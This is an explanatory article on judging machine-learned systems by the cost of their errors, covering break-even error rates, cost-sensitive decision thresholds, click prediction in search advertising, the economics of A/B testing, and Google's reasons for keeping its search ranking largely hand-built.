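# Cost of error as a test for deploying machine-learned optimisation

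## What does it mean to judge a learned system by the cost of its errors?

Cost of error is the harm that one wrong decision does, whoever bears it. It is a criterion for deciding whether a machine-learned system should make a given kind of decision. A system passes if its benefit over whatever would otherwise make the decision outweighs the harm from its mistakes. Engineers and managers apply this criterion, often without naming it, when they let software choose advertisements unsupervised but require a doctor to check a diagnostic model's output.

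In machine-learned optimisation, developers choose a measured score and let a computer adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the score improves, instead of writing out rules. Companies first trusted such models with large numbers of automatic decisions in advertising, ranking and recommendation, where one mistake cost little and data were plentiful. Developers now use the same method for cars, hospitals and AI agents (language-model systems that act through software tools). Whether the old reasoning still holds for these uses depends on what "cost" means and how well anyone can estimate it.

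### Loss and cost

Developers usually adjust the parameters by gradient descent. They collect past examples, each pairing inputs with the answer that turned out to be right. They also choose a loss function, a formula that gives a larger number the further the model's prediction is from the right answer. Training then changes the parameters a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces the loss.

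For example, a model with one parameter, w, might predict w × x. Suppose w starts at 1 and the model is trained on a single example, in which x is 1 and the right answer is 3. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. Its slope is −4, so increasing w would lower the loss. Moving w by one tenth of the slope, in the opposite direction, raises w to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. The procedure is the same for a large neural network, which can have billions of parameters, but the computer calculates a slope for each one, usually from a small batch of examples at a time.

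Training tries to minimise a model's average loss over the training examples. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, point out that this loss is an abstract distance between prediction and truth, and that it need not track loss of life or quality of life. In an invented example, a hospital alarm watches 1,000 patients for sudden deterioration. A needless alarm sends an emergency team to a bed and costs $200, while a missed deterioration costs $9,800 in extra treatment, leaving death aside. Two models that each make ten mistakes are both 99% accurate, but the mistakes cost $2,000 if they are all needless alarms and $98,000 if they are all missed deteriorations.

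An average can also hide where the errors fall. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, describes an imaginary driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Engineers can treat broken train axles as chance events because axles break more or less independently of one another. According to the chapter, model errors are mostly not independent, because the same input produces the same mistake, even in a second copy of the model.

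The average also covers only past cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for predicting which IBM employees would resign. A few of its predictive features came from contracts that bound employees to IBM for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. The pattern fitted the historical data but would not continue. Such a difference between the training cases and those a model meets in use is called a distribution shift, and a low training loss does not rule it out.

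### The break-even error rate

The comparison that matters for deployment is with the baseline, meaning whatever would decide if the learned system did not: a person, a hand-written rule or nothing at all. Let B be the benefit per decision over that baseline, before subtracting the harm from errors. Let e be the probability of an error and C its cost. The expected cost is e × C (with several kinds of error, the sum over the kinds), and the basic rule is to deploy if

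B > e × C.

Dividing by C gives the break-even error rate, B / C. A decision that brings in one cent and can do ten cents of harm breaks even at an error rate of 10%. If the harm is $1,000, it breaks even at one error in 100,000. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), an economic sketch of the same problem, counts the benefit only when a decision is correct. The system is then worth using when (1 − e) × B > e × C, and the break-even rate is B / (B + C). That is about 9% in the first example and almost unchanged in the second.

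Both formulas bury the baseline's own errors inside B, and it helps to dig them out. Suppose a person gets the decision wrong with probability e₀, at the same cost C per error, and the learned system saves S per decision in wages and time. The learned system is the better choice as long as

e < e₀ + S / C.

Suppose the person errs 5% of the time and the software saves $1 per decision. If an error costs $10, the software can err up to 15% of the time and still be worth using. If an error costs $100,000, the limit is 5.001%, so the software has to be about as accurate as the person.

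Rejecting a learned system can also be an expensive mistake. If each error costs $100,000, choosing a person who errs 5% of the time over a model that errs 4% of the time costs an extra $1,000 per decision on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, researchers make this argument against people's reluctance to use algorithms that outperform humans, and mention research suggesting that early adoption of self-driving cars could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The argument depends on the cars outperforming human drivers, and the formula doesn't show how to establish that.

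Sometimes no person could do the job, as in Robohub's example of a company that matches adverts to millions of videos. The fair comparison is then with a crude alternative. For a music service, *When to use Machine Learning*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, suggests either a rule that offers the most popular songs by artists the subscriber has already played or no recommendations at all.

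Safaei and Assadi (2020), in *Regularization and False Alarms Quantification*, go further and argue that machine learning is practically useless at both extremes of error cost. When nobody can quantify the cost of an error, as with failing aircraft engines, managers have to bring in human experts anyway. When an error costs almost nothing, as with film suggestions, the service might as well recommend the new film to every customer. The second claim seems wrong. A film service has thousands of titles and can show only a few on the screen, so it cannot recommend everything to everyone, and a learned ranking can be worth using because it increases B, even if C is zero.

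An evaluator must also measure all costs from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a mistake of this kind in the cost table for a German credit dataset. The table charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should carry the same cost. Measured from that position, the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default. One customer of each of the four types therefore leaves it 4 down, and four repaid loans leave it 4 up, a difference of 8. The table gives a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't change any single lending decision, because on either accounting the bank should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds five sixths, but it distorts comparisons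 between different groups of applicants, such as last year's and this year's.

### When to act and when to abstain

The break-even rate settles whether to use a system at all. Once the system is running, each case comes with its own predicted probability, and the costs determine how high that probability must be before the system should act. Let q be the probability that the event is real. Acting risks a false positive, with expected cost (1 − q) × FP, where FP is the cost of acting on nothing. Holding back risks a false negative, with expected cost q × FN, where FN is the cost of missing a real event. The two are equal at

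q* = FP / (FP + FN),

and the system should act whenever q is above q*. Elkan derives this threshold for two-way decisions in general; the simple form here assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. One consequence is that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Showing an advertisement to someone who ignores it wastes a cent's worth of space and patience, and withholding it from someone who would have clicked forfeits 49 cents. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%, so the company should show the advertisement to anyone with more than a 2% chance of clicking, even if that person will very probably ignore it. For the hospital alarm, a needless call costs $200 and a missed patient costs $9,800, so the threshold is 200 / (200 + 9,800), which is also 2%.

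The two thresholds are the same because the formula depends only on the ratio of the costs, even though every error costs the hospital 20,000 times as much as it costs the advertiser. The size of the costs matters when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the model estimates q at 1% when it is really 5%, and so wrongly holds back. On average, this mistake costs the advertiser 1.5 cents and the hospital $300. A correctly set threshold is therefore no evidence that a system is good enough to use in the hospital.

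Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards to its predicted probabilities. Developers often try to include the costs in training by changing the mix of examples. To move a classifier's cut-off from 50% to 2%, for example, they would keep one in every 49 negative examples. Elkan argues that this has little effect on the models that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

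A system can also abstain, passing the case to a person or a fallback. Chow (1957), in work on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, abstentions and correct readings and looked for the best recognition rule under those weights. In its simplest form, Chow's rule gives every error a weight of 1 and every abstention a weight of c, and the system abstains when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, where the system answers only when one of them is more than 80% probable.

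With unequal costs, the same reasoning means choosing the cheapest of three options. Suppose a doctor's review of the patient's chart costs $50 and is always right. Staying silent is cheapest when q × $9,800 is below $50, which means q is below about 0.5%. Calling the emergency team is cheapest when (1 − q) × $200 is below $50, which means q is above 75%. Between those values, the system should ask the doctor. For the advertisement, the highest expected cost of deciding automatically is just under one cent, at the 2% threshold. Nobody can review an advertisement for less than that, so the system should never abstain. The cost of human review does not fall with the stakes, which largely explains why the advertising system runs without human review and the medical one does not.

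All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are reliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The problem is worst for unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the inputs even with more data, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training set. Most classifiers that learn only to separate one class from another can flag ambiguity but not novelty, because they carry no information about which inputs are common. Such a model may be highly confident about a case unlike any it was trained on. Varshney and Alemzadeh would send rare combinations of features to a person regardless of the model's confidence, as IBM did with an employee in Australia who had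 gone 17 years without promotion and had no counterpart in the data. Human review takes time, so a system that must react within milliseconds can at best stop in an orderly way.

### When the costs themselves are wrong

Developers put much more effort into estimating probabilities than into estimating the costs of mistakes, and Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, argues that this balance is wrong. He took a simple choice between two actions, with costs of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two possible mistakes, and calculated how much the expected loss rises when the decision-maker uses imperfect estimates. Errors in the costs could raise the loss as much as errors of the same size in the probability, and sometimes more. In some cases, typically when one state of the world was much more likely than the other, cost errors alone brought the expected loss to about three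 times the optimum. Simulations with less convenient statistical assumptions gave largely similar results.

The comparison depends partly on its units, since an error of 0.1 is a third of a cost of 0.3 but fairly modest for a probability, which runs from 0 to 1. But Bontempi's underlying reason is sound, because a probability can never be off by more than 1, while a cost can be off by any amount. If a missed deterioration costs $98,000 and not $9,800, the right alarm threshold is about 0.2%. Even with a more accurate model, a hospital that keeps its threshold at 2% will not raise an alarm for a patient with a 1% risk, and will incur an expected cost of $980 instead of $198.

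### What goes into a cost

Part of the difficulty is that C stands for several things that vary separately. One is the size of the harm, which safety engineers often score when they list the ways a component can fail. Another is frequency, which matters because small harms add up. For example, an annoyance worth a tenth of a cent, repeated a billion times, comes to $1 million. Frequency also determines how well the average predicts the total. The total over a billion independent decisions will be close to the expected cost, but over forty operations by a surgical robot it may be far higher, even if the model is the best possible one.

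Errors do less harm when someone notices them at once than when they continue unnoticed. Robohub gives the example of YouTube, where the penalty for bad matching became apparent only when brands noticed their adverts running against hate videos. Errors that a user can reverse, such as a wrong thermostat setting, also do less harm than irreversible ones, such as a fatal train collision.

Errors can also be correlated, meaning that they occur together because many decisions share one model or one cause. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one vehicle fails per day. If all the vehicles run the same model and meet the same misleading condition at the same time, they all fail on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, but the emergency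 services can't cope with 1,000 failures at once.

Finally, the people harmed by a system's errors are often not the ones who set its threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a model for approving solar-panel loans to poor households in rural India. Including the applicant's surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, because a surname in that region strongly indicates religion and caste. A lender that counts only its own losses would still include the surname.

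### Predictability and uncertainty

In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Vasant Dhar (2016), a professor of information systems at New York University, gives managers a map that places each kind of decision by its predictability and its cost per error. Predictability ranges from a coin toss to purely mechanical problems. An upward-sloping "automation frontier" separates the problems fit for machines, which lie below it, from those that need people. Online advertising and high-frequency trading lie below the frontier. Diabetes prediction lies above it because the best systems of the time still produced too many costly false positives and false negatives. A problem's position can change, since better data make it more predictable and tighter regulation raises the cost of an error.

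The break-even formula produces a similar frontier. If a correct decision is worth 1, a system that is right 90% of the time breaks even at a cost of 9 per error, one that is right 99% of the time at 99, and one that is right 99.9% of the time at 999. Plotted against accuracy, the break-even cost curves steeply upwards, much like the stricter of Dhar's two frontiers. The positions on the map are Dhar's own judgements, however, and the one for driverless cars shows a weakness. They sit near the predictable end because the physics of driving is well understood, but Dhar also names unfamiliar "edge cases" as perhaps the biggest challenge for learning machines, and a single position for average predictability leaves these out.

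Varshney and Alemzadeh include that missing element in their definition of safety. Borrowing from the engineering literature, they define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about outcomes severe enough to count as harms. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known, as in a casino. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing the probabilities. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep this distinction, though they acknowledge that some decision theorists think a rational person can always supply a probability, even if only a subjective one. Training on average loss reduces risk but does not reduce uncertainty about whether the training examples represent the cases to come.

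They think this omission is acceptable for what they call data products, such as advertising placement, media recommendation and spam filtering. Developers of these products can train on billions of data points and check the results in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons on live users, and a bad recommendation does no immediate severe harm. They acknowledge that an advertisement for a worse-paid job might eventually lower someone's quality of life, but set this aside as delayed and hypothetical. They judge decisions about people, such as parole, loans and medical treatment, and physical systems, such as cars and surgical robots, differently, because the harms are direct and the training data may cover only a small part of what can happen. For example, a surgical robot may learn from elementary suturing gestures by well-trained surgeons and then have to operate on a real patient.

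They close by observing that applications with costlier errors also tend to be more uncertain. This rests on a handful of examples and no measurements, but a plausible mechanism is that developers can let a system make millions of minor mistakes and record them, while nobody would let them do the same with fatal ones. If the pattern holds, the rule B > e × C is hardest to apply where it matters most. A hospital with a new surgical robot faces a large C and can do little more than guess e, whereas an advertiser knows e to several decimal places and would survive being wrong about it.

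## Why did advertising and recommendation adopt gradient-trained models first?

Search engines charge advertisers only when someone clicks, so an advertisement that nobody clicks earns nothing for the space it takes up. The company therefore has to estimate how likely the person searching is to click on an advertisement before choosing what to show. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes one such estimator. It puts revenue from this kind of advertising at $25 billion a year or more, which was the overwhelming majority of income for Google, Yahoo and Bing. Slightly better estimates were therefore worth a lot of money, and every page of search results supplied more examples for improving them.

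### One auction, step by step

Advertisers choose keywords in advance and bid the most they would pay for a click. When someone types a query, the search engine finds advertisements with matching keywords. For each one, a model estimates the probability p that this person will click if the advertisement appears at the top of the page. Multiplying p by the bid b gives a rank score, which is roughly the revenue the search company can expect from showing the advertisement once. The search engine then displays the advertisements in order of rank score.

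*Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2016) gives a simplified example in which three advertisers compete for the query "flowers".

| Bid per click | Estimated click probability | Rank score | Price per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | 10% | 10 cents | $0.80 |
| $2.00 | 4% | 8 cents | $1.25 |
| $0.10 | 50% | 5 cents | $0.05 |

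The second advertiser bid twice as much as the first but appears below it, because people are much less likely to click on its advertisement. Neither pays its full bid. Each pays just enough to keep its position, which is the next rank score down divided by its own click probability:

price = (p of the next advertisement × b of the next advertisement) / own p.

The first advertiser's price is 8 cents / 0.10, or 80 cents, and the second's is 5 cents / 0.04, or $1.25. The third's depends on a competitor or a minimum price outside the example. Economists call this a generalised second-price auction. Its designers wanted to discourage advertisers from constantly adjusting their bids, as they might if each paid its full bid. Bing's real formula was more complicated and could include criteria such as the relevance of the page the advertisement linked to.

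The search engine then shows the advertisements and records y = 1 for each one that the user clicks and y = 0 for each one that the user ignores. These records become training examples. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, explain how Google's system learned from them. Its model had a weight for each feature that might matter, such as a word in the query or in the advertisement. To make a prediction, it added up the weights of the features present, giving a total z, and converted the total to a probability:

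p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This method is logistic regression. If p is the predicted probability of a click, the loss is −log p after a click and −log(1 − p) after no click, so a confident wrong prediction produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. For a feature that is either present or absent, the slope of the loss with respect to its weight is p − y when the feature is present and zero otherwise, where y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

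Suppose three features are present, the model predicts a 4% chance of a click, and each update moves the weights by a tenth of the slope. If the user clicks, the slope is 0.04 − 1 = −0.96, so each weight rises by 0.096 and the prediction for the same advertisement rises to 5.3%. If the user doesn't click, each weight falls by 0.004 and the prediction falls to 3.95%. A click moves the weights 24 times as far as a non-click, but when the true click rate is 4%, there are 24 non-clicks for every click, so the movements cancel out on average and the prediction stays near 4%. When the true rate is higher, the prediction rises.

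### Why the price depends on calibration

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. If it gives each of many impressions (single showings of an advertisement) a 2% chance of a click, about 2% of them should lead to clicks.

The model's click probabilities must be accurate as well as correctly ordered, because they also set the price. Suppose the model gives the first florist a click probability of 20% when the true figure is 10%. The florist still comes first, but its price per click falls from 80 cents to 40 cents (8 cents / 0.20), and the search engine earns 4 cents per impression instead of 8. An estimate of 9% would also keep the florist first, but would overcharge it at 89 cents per click. At 7%, the florist would lose the top position to an advertisement with a lower expected value.

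If the model doubled every probability, however, neither the order nor these prices would change, because each price depends on the ratio of two probabilities. The error would still matter if the company compared rank scores with a fixed minimum. A model distorts the auction most when it overestimates the click probabilities of some advertisements but not others. McMahan and colleagues therefore aimed for good calibration across many ways of dividing the data. They added a correction layer that adjusts the predictions by comparing predicted with observed click rates. The correction can stretch or squeeze the scale of probabilities, but it never reverses the order of two predictions on the same slice of data.

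Calibration also let engineers divide the work. If the click model's predicted probabilities matched actual click rates, one group could improve the model while another worked on the auction.

### From Bing to YouTube

Microsoft held internal competitions to find the most accurate and scalable click predictor for Bing. The entry by Graepel and colleagues, adPredictor, tied for first place in the first competition and won the next one on accuracy. By the summer of 2009 it had replaced Bing's previous predictor, and it later handled all of Bing's sponsored search traffic.

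adPredictor stores a mean and a measure of uncertainty for each weight, instead of a single number. A click changes the uncertain weights of a new advertisement a lot and those of a familiar one very little. The updates come from an approximation to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, so this is not strictly gradient descent. But adPredictor followed the same cycle of predicting, showing and updating as Google's model, and it also adjusted its weights incrementally. It could handle overlapping features, such as an advertiser and one of its campaigns. The comparison method, naive Bayes, treats each feature as independent evidence and so tends to count the same evidence twice.

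Google's model had billions of coefficients but a simple structure, with one layer rather than the many layers of a deep neural network. A typical example contained only a few hundred features, and the computer needed to process each example only once. In some of the models, half of the distinct features occurred just once in billions of training examples.

The largest gain that McMahan and colleagues report came from giving each feature its own training step size. They explain the idea with ten coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. After thousands of flips of one coin, its estimate should move only slightly with each new result, but the estimate for a coin with three flips should still move a lot. A single step size for the whole model shrinks at the same rate for both coins. Using separate step sizes reduced AucLoss, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen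 non-click above a randomly chosen click (counting ties as half), by 11.2%. Engineers at the company considered a 1% reduction large. If AucLoss had started at 20%, it would have fallen to about 17.8%.

Google's advertising engineers saved computing power by training on every query that led to a click but only a fraction of the rest. This sampling would make clicks look much more common than they are, so a system that keeps one unclicked query in ten corrects for it by counting each of them ten times in the loss. Some fashionable techniques failed altogether, including dropout, which randomly removes features during training. Dropout had worked well for images, but on sparse advertising data it seemed only to reduce the amount of information available. For its ordinary search results, Google relied on largely hand-built ranking for longer before bringing in learned models.

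Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and over a million active advertisers when its engineers published *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Their model combined decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, with logistic regression. It outperformed either method alone by more than 3%, which the engineers considered a significant gain for the whole system.

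YouTube's problem was different because no advertiser bids for a place among the recommendations. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. The first narrows the catalogue to a few hundred candidate videos, and the second ranks them. The first network replaced matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each video by a short list of numbers and looks for good matches between the lists. Early versions of the network imitated that method, using only the videos a user had already watched. The paper reports dramatic improvements from deep learning.

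These gains cannot be compared with one another, because each company used its own data and its own measure, and judged the gain against its own earlier system. No outsider could rerun the tests. But the companies had little reason to fool themselves, since a worse model would have reduced their income.

Models of this kind have since grown larger, and several companies now train neural networks on long sequences of each user's past actions, with designs related to those of language models. The prediction task is much the same, and Phillips, Pop and colleagues, writing later from Google, still describe click prediction as a central problem for large advertising systems. The notes on YouTube's system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2026), which reuse the 2016 paper's title, treat that paper as a landmark in the design of large recommendation systems. A bigger network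 costs more to run, which reduces the benefit per decision, but the harm from showing someone the wrong video doesn't depend on the network's size.

### Why mistakes were tolerable

None of these models was especially accurate about individuals. If a perfectly calibrated model gives people a 2% chance of responding to an advertisement, about 98 out of 100 of them will ignore it. The companies could tolerate this inaccuracy because of the conditions in which they used the models.

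One reason is that a single mistake cost very little. If a site earns $2 per thousand impressions, each impression is worth a fifth of a cent. Even if a wrong choice loses all of that, it takes 4.9 million wrong choices to lose $9,800, the cost of one missed deterioration in the invented hospital example. Under pay-per-click, much of the loss also falls on the company that runs the model. In a conference talk, McMahan and colleagues argued that this aligns the incentives, since a search engine that is paid only for clicks wants to show relevant advertisements. This is partly right, but misleading advertisements can attract clicks too, and some harms do not appear in click records.

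The alternatives to a model were also poor. Bing had to serve many tens of millions of impressions an hour and respond to each request within about 100 milliseconds, so people could not have made the choices. A simple rule could rank advertisements by bid alone. In the flower example, that rule would put the $2.00 bidder first and charge it the next bid, $1.00. With a 4% chance of a click, the search engine would expect to earn 4 cents from the top position. Ranking by expected revenue would give it a 10% chance of earning 80 cents, for an expected 8 cents. A model could therefore make quite a lot of errors and still earn more than the simple rule.

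Advertising and recommendation systems also received feedback quickly. People usually click within moments or not at all, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. Google tested its model on each new example before training on it, so all the data served both purposes. Engineers could track the results hourly and break them down by country or topic to catch declines that an improved average could hide. Frequent updates also limited the damage from distribution shift, because examples of new behaviour soon entered the training data when tastes or seasons changed.

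Fast feedback left one kind of error uncorrected. Graepel and colleagues point out that the model's predictions determine which advertisements appear in its future training data. If the model wrongly gives a new advertisement a very low click probability, the advertisement never appears, so it receives no clicks that could correct the estimate.

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an advertisement that does not currently look best. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues compare an advertisement with 3 clicks from 12 impressions to one with 30 clicks from 100. The observed rates are 25% and 30%, but the first has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be 40%. Suppose a click on either is worth 10 cents. If the first advertisement's true rate is 25%, giving it 100 more impressions costs about 50 cents in lost revenue. If it is 40%, the company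 gains an extra cent on every later impression. Errors cost so little that a company can afford to make some deliberately, and without them its model would stop receiving data about alternatives.

### How much a trial costs

Stored data can't fully settle whether a new model is better, because they record how people responded to the advertisements the old model chose, and the new model would choose others. Yi, Chen and colleagues report in *Predictive Model Performance* that Microsoft often found a substantial discrepancy between a model's scores on stored data and its performance on live traffic. At YouTube, Covington and Adams used offline measures during development but made the final decision using live A/B tests, which let them detect subtle changes in click rates, watch time and other measures of engagement.

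The number of impressions that an A/B test needs in each group of users, or arm, is approximately

n = 16 × σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To limit false alarms to 5%, analysts ignore any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, they need it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ², or about 16σ² / δ².

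For a click rate of 2%, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A relative improvement of 1% raises the rate to 2.02%, so δ is 0.0002. The formula gives 16 × 0.0196 / 0.0002², or about 7.8 million impressions per arm.

A site with a billion impressions a day gets 10 million from 1% of one day's traffic, which would be impossible for most experiments. At $2 per thousand, those impressions bring in $20,000. If the new model earns 10% less than the old one, the trial costs about $2,000. If it earns 1% more and the company adopts it everywhere, revenue rises by about $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year.

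Larger defects show up sooner because they are easier to see. The figures in the table apply if the new model receives 1% of the traffic and the engineers stop the test as soon as they have enough impressions.

| Relative change in click rate | Impressions per arm | Time needed | Revenue lost if the new model is worse by this much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78,400 | 11 minutes | $16 |
| 1% | 7.8 million | 19 hours | $157 |
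| 0.1% | 784 million | 78 days | $1,568 |

Smaller defects are harder to find because detecting a change one-tenth the size requires a sample 100 times as large. To detect a change of 0.1% in a reasonable time, the company would have to send a much larger share of its traffic to the new model.

The real figures would be less favourable. The calculation treats every impression as independent, but one person may account for hundreds, and people behave differently in the morning and at night. Engineers who keep checking a test and stop as soon as the result looks significant will also raise more false alarms than they intended. Even if these problems made the required sample ten times larger, a site of this size could still detect a 10% decline within two hours, for about $160.

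At the 5% significance level, about 25 out of 1,000 changes that have no effect will look like improvements by chance. A company that adopts these false alarms makes its software more complicated but loses little revenue.

After a successful trial, engineers can increase the new model's share of traffic in stages, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, and check the results each time. A staged rollout limits the damage from correlated errors, such as a software fault that affects every advertisement at once. If the new model earns nothing for a day, the loss is $20,000 on 1% of the traffic and $2 million on all of it. As long as the old model is running, engineers can undo the change by sending the traffic back to it.

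By rolling back a faulty model, a company can restore the old service almost immediately, and no single impression does much damage in the meantime. Users still lose the attention they spent on bad advertisements, and the faulty model's choices remain in the training data unless someone removes them.

### Clicks and sales

All of these measurements concern clicks, but a florist buys advertising to sell more flowers than it would have sold otherwise. A person who clicks on its advertisement may have been about to order anyway, while another may see the advertisement, never click and walk into the shop a week later. The florist can only learn the advertisement's effect on sales by comparing people who had the chance to see it with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised experiment.

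Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 advertising experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and together they represented $2.8 million in digital advertising. The median confidence interval for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an interval from −50% to +50%, for example, can't tell whether it is losing or making $5 million on a $10 million budget.

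This is partly because individual spending varies so much. Most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a given week, and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly about ten times the average. Clicks are nearly as variable relative to their average, with a standard deviation seven times the average at a 2% click rate. The greater difficulty is that the effect of advertising on sales is small relative to this variation. In an earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao explain that even a small effect can be profitable because the advertising costs so little per person.

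Suppose customers spend an average of $10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. The campaign costs 10 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as profit before paying for the advertising. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 20 cents per person and returns 50% if it raises them by 30 cents. To tell these outcomes apart, an experiment must detect a difference of 10 cents, which by the same formula as before takes 16 × 100² / 0.10², or 16 million people in each arm. Advertising to one arm would cost $1.6 million, while the campaigns that Lewis and Rao studied cost $112,000 on average. They estimate that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks, which is more than many firms can manage.

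A World Bank blog post gives more detailed results from a working-paper version. Only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect on customers' behaviour. Only three could distinguish a return of zero from a return of 50% over two weeks.

The advertisers mostly couldn't tell whether the advertising had worked, even with randomised experiments on a scale that few other industries could match. The search engine is in a better position because it sells clicks and can count them. It can show that a new model earns more revenue without knowing whether the extra clicks lead to extra sales. An unproductive impression costs the advertiser just as little, but the advertiser largely has to guess the benefit side of the break-even rule. A model that becomes better at finding people who were going to buy anyway would increase clicks and pass the A/B test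 while adding nothing to the florist's sales.

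## Why did Google keep its search ranking largely hand-built?

While Google's advertising engineers were training models with billions of coefficients, its search engineers ranked the ordinary results on the same page with a formula tuned largely by hand. Google had enough data and expertise for either method, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference.

Anand Rajaraman discussed the choice with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, and *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes Rajaraman's blog post about it at length. Google found the pages that contained the user's keywords and ranked them by combining about 200 signals, which are measurements of a page or of its fit to the query. The task seemed ideal for machine learning, since the number of inputs was manageable and users and paid raters supplied plenty of examples. Norvig said Google's best learned model did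 as well as the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality measures, and sometimes better, but Google had not adopted it.

Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, as the experts who had written the formula thought they could beat a learned model. The other was fear that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on queries very different from its training data. The search team believed the hand-tuned formula was less prone to such errors, but Rajaraman gives no figures for how often either system failed badly.

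Google had long feared a catastrophic failure in search. In *Challenges in Running a Commercial Web Search Engine*, slides from his time in charge of Google's ranking, Singhal counted over 200 million queries a day, more than 100 million of them unique, in 90 languages, and wrote that Google couldn't risk a catastrophic failure in any of those languages. An average score can hide such a failure. By Singhal's figures, 2,700 test queries are enough to show that a 5% improvement is real. A language that accounts for one query in a thousand would supply about three of those 2,700, so a new ranker could fail completely in that language and still win the comparison.

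KDnuggets' *Can a Machine Learning Algorithm ever be fully trusted?* (2008) reports that Google ran the learned ranker in parallel with the formula and got very similar results. It also quotes Rajaraman's follow-up question of whether anyone could trust a learned model to fly an aircraft, drive a car or trade shares if Google would not trust one to rank search results.

Whether to deploy a learned model also depends on how good the alternative is. Google's engineers already had a formula that scored about as well, so they gave up little measured quality by rejecting the learned model. The developers of a driverless car may have no hand-written rule that recognises pedestrians nearly as well as a learned one. Google's refusal shows that its engineers wanted a reason to switch, but it doesn't settle what to do when the alternative is much worse.

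### Curves that an engineer can read

Much of the public evidence about how the ranking formula works comes from the antitrust case in which the US Justice Department accused Google of illegally dominating online search. One exhibit, the department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes from a conversation with Hyung-Jin Kim, who had worked on several of the main signals. Kim said that engineers had "hand-crafted" almost every signal and could therefore analyse and adjust it. The exceptions were two deep-learning systems, RankBrain and DeepRank.

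Kim named three fundamental signals: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and how long earlier users stayed there before returning to the results. Together they largely determine a page's topicality, or relevance to the query. Another score, quality, measures how trustworthy the page is and mostly stays the same across queries.

To turn a raw measurement into a signal, engineers look at the data, choose a curve, often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid, and decide where its threshold should be. For example, a signal for the time x that users spend on a page, in seconds, might be

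s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 30)/10)).

A visit of 10 seconds scores 0.12, one of 30 seconds scores 0.5 and one of 50 seconds scores 0.88. Beyond a minute or two, extra time barely changes the score. An engineer who thinks 0.5 is too high for a 30-second visit can move the midpoint to 40 seconds and plot the result.

Engineers sometimes pick the midpoint by eye, but Kim described this as the extreme case. For most signals, they fit the curve by regression, using page content, clicks and raters' labels. Regression is a form of machine learning, and Google's advertising model uses the same curve, a sigmoid, to turn a total into a probability. So the search team was willing to learn from data, but wanted each learned piece to be small enough for a person to read and repair.

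The pieces then have to fit together. U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit from the same case, says that Google uses more than 100 raw signals and groups them into a few top-level ones. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

T = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + …

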